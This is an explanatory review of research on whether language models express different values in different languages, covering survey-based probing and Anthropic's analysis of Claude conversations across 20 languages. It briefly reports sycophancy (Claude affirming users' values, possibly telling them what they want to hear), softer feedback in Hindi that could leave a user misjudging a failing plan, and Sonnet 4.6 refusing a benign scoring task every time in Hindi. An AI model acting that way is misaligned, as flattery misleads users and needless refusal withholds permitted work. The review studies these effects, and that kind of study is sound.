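A LessWrong post from March 2026, *Do Frontier LLMs Still Express Different Values in Different Languages?*, tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) in four languages. The models scored topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society", with 20 answers per topic in each language. Scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion were generally lower in Arabic, and scores for Islam, Christianity and religion in general were higher. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech varied comparatively little.

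The Arabic results are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and they agree with the small shift towards Egyptians that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found. The Chinese results don't fit the hypothesis, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored homosexuality relatively high in Chinese, although acceptance of it in China is low by international standards. The post did not compare the scores with survey data. Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer all 20 times in Hindi, so safety responses can vary with the language too.

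### Format, order and scoring

The results could also depend on how researchers format the questions and read the answers. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, tested this with 206 WVS questions in English. They varied the instructions, swapped the option labels so that "very important" became D instead of A, and replaced the letters with numbers. They also compared three ways of reading an answer: the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole answer, and the text the model wrote. Every method gave noticeably different answers when the format changed, though larger models' answers changed less. In some models, more than half of the answers could change depending on whether the researchers measured the probability of the letter "A" with or without a space before it.

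A model may favour the first option more strongly in one language than in another, which would look like a difference in values. Reversing the options in every language would be a simple way to check for this, and averaging the results over both orders would remove much of the bias.

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) varied how four small models produced their answers to 143 WVS questions and measured the average squared difference between their answers and people's. By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. When Mistral's model gave its reasons first and Libovický sampled many answers, it differed from Americans by 0.022, about as much as two Western countries differ from each other. When the same model gave its reasons first but always chose the most probable next word, the difference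 on the same questions rose to 0.188, far more than between Germans and Iranians.

A model can also come close to a population's average answers while combining individual answers in unrealistic ways. People who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared the correlations between all pairs of answers and found that national populations differed from one another by 0.64 to 0.95 on this measure. The Mistral setup with the best averages differed from Americans by 1.62 because its answers were too strongly correlated.

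Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write scenarios in which a person's values should affect a decision. For a question about the importance of family, for example, a character could take elderly parents into the home or look for assisted living nearby. In most cases the correlation between a model's survey answers and its ratings of such actions was only 0.1 to 0.3, so the answers accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Rating a character's choice is not behaviour either, so the link between survey answers and what a model does in ordinary conversations could be weaker or stronger.

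These objections rule out precise claims. For example, the difference between 0.073 for GPT-5.4 and 0.075 for Gemini is not meaningful, especially because Gemini answered only 79% of the questions in that condition. The results also do not establish that a model "has" Egyptian or Dutch values.

The format is less likely to explain the broader pattern. Wedgwood and colleagues, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, and Vicario and colleagues used different prompts, numbers of answers and measures of agreement, and none found that language alone reliably made models answer like its speakers. Both studies that checked across many languages whether models matched rich, mostly Western countries more closely found that they did. Shen and colleagues averaged over three sets of instructions and several option formats and still found that naming a country brought nearly all models closer to its people. The Arabic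 shifts on sexuality and religion are plausible, but they need to be tested with reversed options and a second translation.

### Models as simulated respondents

Some researchers use models in place of survey participants, because simulating a thousand Kenyans costs far less than interviewing them. The results above suggest that changing the prompt language is a poor way to do this in cross-cultural research on AI. Someone who asked in Hindi whether AI will do more good than harm would be asking a model that, on the evidence so far, resembles Germans more than Indians. Naming the country and asking the model to predict how people there would answer is a better method, but it has been most successful on religion, where national differences are large and well known.

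None of the WVS questions in these studies is about AI. The closest ones are about science and technology, and models did poorly on some of them. When prompts differed only in language, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found an average correlation of −0.24 between models' and people's answers on whether the world is better off because of science and technology. On how important it is to know about science in daily life, the correlation was negative with every type of prompt, and lowest when an English prompt named the culture. People's answers to such questions differ less between countries than their answers about religion, so models have less of a pattern to reproduce.

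GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues. It predicted that people in Argentina and Colombia would be slightly more optimistic about science and technology than the world average, but they were less so. A researcher who relied on such predictions could mistake the model's error for a real difference in optimism. Attitudes to AI also depend on trust in governments and companies, and GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated this trust among people in India and missed the unusually high trust among people in China.

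Simulated respondents would be even less suitable for studying differences within a country. Rice and Wu found that most disagreement about AI is between people in the same economy, which a single prediction per country leaves out. Asking the model many times produces some variation, but Libovický's results suggest that its answers to different questions would not correlate the way people's answers do. A test of measurement invariance relies on these correlations, so running it on simulated answers would test the model's response patterns and reveal little about how people understand the questionnaire.

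Researchers could run a fair test using the question about AI in the eighth wave of the WVS. They would have a model predict the answers in each country, with the prompt in both English and the local language and the options in both orders. The model would need to have finished training before the results became public, or it might reproduce them from its training data. Its predictions should also be more accurate than using the international average for every country. Until a model passes such a test, its simulated answers are useful mainly for trying out a questionnaire before interviewing people.

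## Values in real conversations across languages

A questionnaire records which option a model picks when a researcher makes it choose. Ordinary users ask a model to comment on a business plan or help with a quarrel, and its answers may lean towards encouragement in one language and accuracy in another. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, measured such differences in 309,815 conversations with Claude. "Values" here means priorities visible in the answers. Anthropic does not claim that Claude itself holds them, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

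### From conversations to four axes

Anthropic sampled roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of a model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) with one of the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, and in each one the user gave Claude a subjective task.

Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, an earlier study of conversations from February 2025, supplied a list of 3,307 values. The researchers merged values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339, such as "encouragement", "accuracy" and "harm reduction". Sonnet 4.6 then marked each value as present or absent in Claude's side of every conversation. Claude also labelled the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the researchers could adjust for them.

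Answers that express warmth often express encouragement too, and less often rigour. Dimensionality reduction, a statistical technique, uses such patterns to combine the value labels into a few axes. In an invented, simplified example, Claude expresses encouragement in 40% and accuracy in 70% of conversations in which a nervous user asks about a business plan. An answer with encouragement but no accuracy has 0.6 more encouragement than expected and 0.7 less accuracy, which puts it 1.3 points towards warmth. An answer with both has 0.3 more accuracy than expected, so it is only 0.3 points towards warmth (0.6 − 0.3). The real axes give every label a weight, but most of the weights are small.

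The table shows which languages Anthropic places nearest the ends of each axis.

| Axis | Towards the first end | Towards the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |

Languages differ most on the first two axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude uses more polite language and humour and more often affirms the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenges assumptions, corrects details and asks for evidence. In Dutch it readily admits its errors, while in Indonesian it focuses on getting results. According to The Decoder, both ends of some axes can appear in the same conversation, such as candour and execution, or depth and brevity.

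### How large the differences are

The four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the adjustments. If all 339 labels varied equally and independently, four axes would capture only about 1.2%, so the axes describe real patterns. But they leave out most of the variation, and two languages with the same position on all four axes could still differ on many individual values.

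Anthropic reports the models' distances in standard deviations across all conversations. Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 towards deference and Opus 4.7 is 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time. Differences between the three models would account for only about 3% of the variation on that axis.

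The article's text ranks the languages but doesn't give the size of the differences between them. If Hindi conversations averaged 0.4 standard deviations warmer than Russian ones, slightly more than the largest gap between models, a Russian conversation would still be warmer than a Hindi one about 39% of the time. A user would hardly notice such a difference in a single answer, but it could matter over hundreds of answers or millions of users.

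Each language has about 15,500 conversations, so the 95% margin of sampling error for the gap between two languages is only about 0.02 standard deviations. Errors in the adjustments or the labels are a more serious concern.

### Who writes to a chatbot in which language

Many users can choose among several languages when they talk to a chatbot. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. Most students mainly used the Creole with family (74%) and friends (83%), and 60% mainly used Dutch at university. Yet two-thirds named English as their language for AI. A collection of their English chatbot conversations would therefore include many people who use English for little else.

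Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. The share of messages in the Creole or Spanish rose from 15% in the first to 24% in the second. Over the whole sample, chance could explain this rise (p = 0.08). The rise was statistically significant among the 18 students who used GPT-5.5 (from 3% to 22%), but the share stayed at about 24% among the 24 who used Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers had not assigned the models at random, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of students.

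The conversation about culture also always came second, after students had seen how the chatbot handled their languages. The chatbot always opened in English, which probably encouraged students to reply in English. A comparison group of 20 international students makes it more plausible that the topic affected which language students used, since this group's share of English messages fell from 99% to 87% when the subject changed to culture.

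Anthropic's adjustment for task and topic should remove much of this kind of difference, but it is less likely to remove differences between the people themselves. Among the students in Curaçao and Aruba, those who rated themselves one point more familiar with AI on a five-point scale switched languages about 1.3 times less. Bush and colleagues suggest that frequent users may have learned that English gets better results. If the same is true elsewhere, English conversations involve more experienced users, who may want corrections more than compliments. Anthropic acknowledges that age, profession and region could also affect the values Claude expresses.

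### Adjusting with imperfect labels

The adjustments rely on labels that Claude assigned, and errors in those labels leave part of the original difference in place. In an invented example, 50% of Hindi users and 30% of Russian users want reassurance, and in both languages Claude encourages 70% of the users who want it and 40% of the others. Overall, Claude encourages 55% of Hindi users and 49% of Russian users, even though language has no effect on how it treats them.

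If the labels were perfect, comparing users who want the same thing would reduce the 6-point gap to zero. If the labeller is right only 80% of the time about each user, a gap of about 4 points remains, and a researcher would attribute it to language. This happens even though the labeller is equally accurate in both languages.

Adjusting for users' values can also remove too much. If Claude is warmer in Hindi from its first reply, users may write more warmly in return. The adjustment would then attribute part of Claude's effect to the users. Only an experiment could show which of these errors is larger.

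Sending the same requests in several languages avoids both problems. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude this way in six languages and found that its French answers had about 30% more words than its German ones. Grammar explains some of the gap, because German often uses one word where French uses two (*Krankenversicherung*, *assurance maladie*). The test is still useful evidence that answers can vary by language even when users haven't chosen the language. Applying Anthropic's 339 labels to answers from such a test would show how much of the difference in warmth remains.

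### A Claude model as the labeller

Sonnet 4.6 labelled its own conversations and those of two closely related models. Anthropic warned in the 2025 study that a Claude labeller might tend to find behaviour close to its own principles. The labeller's errors would distort the comparison between languages only if they differed by language. For example, Hindi speakers add *ji* to a name out of ordinary respect, and a labeller might count this as warmth.

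To check whether language biased the labels, Anthropic had 800 conversations translated into eight languages and tested the labelling on them, according to The Decoder. Each conversation has the same content in every version, so if the Hindi version is labelled as warmer, the difference comes from the language or the translation. Anthropic also reviewed labels manually, but it does not rule out some remaining bias.

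The small size of the effects is one reason for caution. If conversations' positions on an axis before and after translation have a correlation of 0.8, a check with 800 pairs in one language could measure a labelling bias to within about 0.04 standard deviations. With 100 pairs in each of eight languages, the margin for each language would be about 0.12, as large as some of the differences Anthropic reports between models. Eight languages would also cover fewer than half of the 20 in the study.

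A translated conversation may also lack the features most likely to mislead the labeller. A translator who starts from a plain English answer has no reason to add the courtesies that Claude might use in Hindi, so the labeller could pass the check and still misread Claude's original Hindi. Such features mattered in Shrestha's (2026) *Beyond Surface Cues*, an audit of 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. Translation made the source language much harder to identify, and removing names made it harder still. Shrestha warns that multilingual audits can mistake surface cues for cultural understanding.

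However, the test of Claude on identical prompts found that its answers read like translations of English templates. If so, translated conversations are closer to Claude's ordinary output than to a native speaker's writing, which makes the check more informative. Blind ratings by native speakers would settle this, as they would for Anthropic's interviews. The raters could judge answers to invented requests, so nobody would have to read private conversations.

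### Adaptation or uneven training

Even a perfectly measured difference could be good or bad for users. Anthropic leaves open how much of the variation is a proper response to different conversational norms and how much comes from uneven training. In its example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of the plan because Claude framed its assessment differently.

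Suppose Claude reviews a plan that will run out of money in six months. If it says so gently in Hindi and bluntly in Russian, and both readers understand that they need more funding, it has adapted its manner. If the Hindi reader thinks the plan is sound, Claude has served her worse than the Russian reader. Counting critical words would not distinguish these cases, because a mild hint can be a serious warning where people rarely criticise directly. Researchers could plant the same faults in a plan, ask for feedback in each language, and have native speakers read the feedback and list the problems they would fix.

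Conversational norms could justify some gaps between languages more easily than others. Politeness is partly a matter of convention, so Arabic speakers may expect the extra warmth Claude shows in Arabic. Giving them fewer warnings about risk is harder to defend. Claude leans most towards caution in English and most towards deference in Arabic, although this is one of the two axes on which languages differ least.

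The profiles show some signs of uneven training. The English profile leans towards caution, rigour, depth and candour, as does Opus 4.7's, while the Arabic profile leans the opposite way on all four axes. This pattern would fit with training having shaped Opus 4.7's character more fully in English than in Arabic. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. It has about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language, so it could test this by checking whether the gap between English and Arabic is wider in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6.

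Bush and colleagues also cite research by Kazemi and colleagues on how closely models' answers match values measured in surveys. The amount of online material in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in this match for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4-turbo. Both models are old. Languages with more online material also tend to be spoken in richer countries, which may explain part of the relationship.

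But the amount of data cannot easily explain why Claude is most candid in Dutch, which has far less text online than English. The Dutch have a reputation for frankness, so cultural adaptation is a reasonable explanation, but Claude could also have learned the reputation and be imitating it. The finding that Claude's answers in other languages read like translated English, without local customs or conventions, is some evidence against careful cultural adaptation.

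The earlier study had a similar problem with individual users. Claude tended to repeat the values people expressed and strongly supported them in 28.2% of cases. Anthropic could not tell how much of the repetition was empathy and how much was sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Claude's constitution, the document that sets out its intended character, does not specify how Claude's values should vary by language. Asking speakers of each language what they want would help but not settle every case, because people may enjoy praise that leads them to a bad decision.

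### Whether the answers shape attitudes to AI

The answers people receive in their language might influence what they think of AI. Someone who regularly gets encouragement in Hindi could come to see AI as kind, while a Russian speaker whose mistakes it often corrects could see it as competent or cold. If surveys then found Hindi speakers more favourable to AI, the difference would be real but would come partly from how the product behaves in Hindi. This is a hypothesis, because Anthropic measured what Claude expressed, not how that affected users.

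The idea is plausible because people consult chatbots on matters they care about. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in roughly 6% of a million sampled conversations, people sought advice on what to do next, such as whether to take a job. But an affirming chatbot could also have the opposite effect, since people who want a frank opinion may trust it less. The effect also can't have created the optimism about AI that Rice and Wu found in India, because that survey predates ChatGPT.

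The students in Curaçao and Aruba completed the AI Attitude Scale, and their scores were not significantly related to the languages they used in the chats. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the groups had only 18 and 24 students, so only a correlation above about 0.4 would have been significant. Ten minutes of conversation could also show little about how months of use affect attitudes.

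Anthropic proposes asking users how much they trust Claude and comparing their answers with the values it expresses. This would be practical, since the company has already interviewed Claude users in 70 languages, but people who already like AI may also get warmer answers from it. To avoid that problem, researchers could randomly give Hindi speakers a warmer or a more rigorous version of the same chatbot for a month, then ask both groups the same questions about AI in Hindi. Any difference beyond chance would come from the chatbot's manner, and its size would show whether the gaps between languages are large enough to affect a national survey.
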